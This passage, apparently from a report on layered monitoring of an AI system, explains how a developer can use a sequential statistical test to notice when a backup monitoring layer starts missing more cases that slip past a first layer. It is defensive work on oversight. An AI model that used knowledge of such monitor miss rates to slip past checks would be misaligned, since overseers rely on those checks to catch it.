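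A small regular check can detect such changes. If the 4% layer used to miss 20% of what got past the 3% layer, it should miss about 10 of 50 new cases that get past the 3% layer. If the rate hasn't changed, it would miss 16 or more only about 3% of the time. But a team that checks every week will eventually see a false alarm.

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a reliability test that stays valid however often the team checks the results, and a developer could adapt it to track misses. A score starts at 1. It doubles each time the 4% layer misses one of these cases and falls by a quarter each time the layer catches one. If the chance of a miss on each case is at most 20%, regardless of earlier results, the score doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the miss rate rose to 50%, the score would typically reach 20 after about 15 cases, and the developer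 would know to measure the pathway again.
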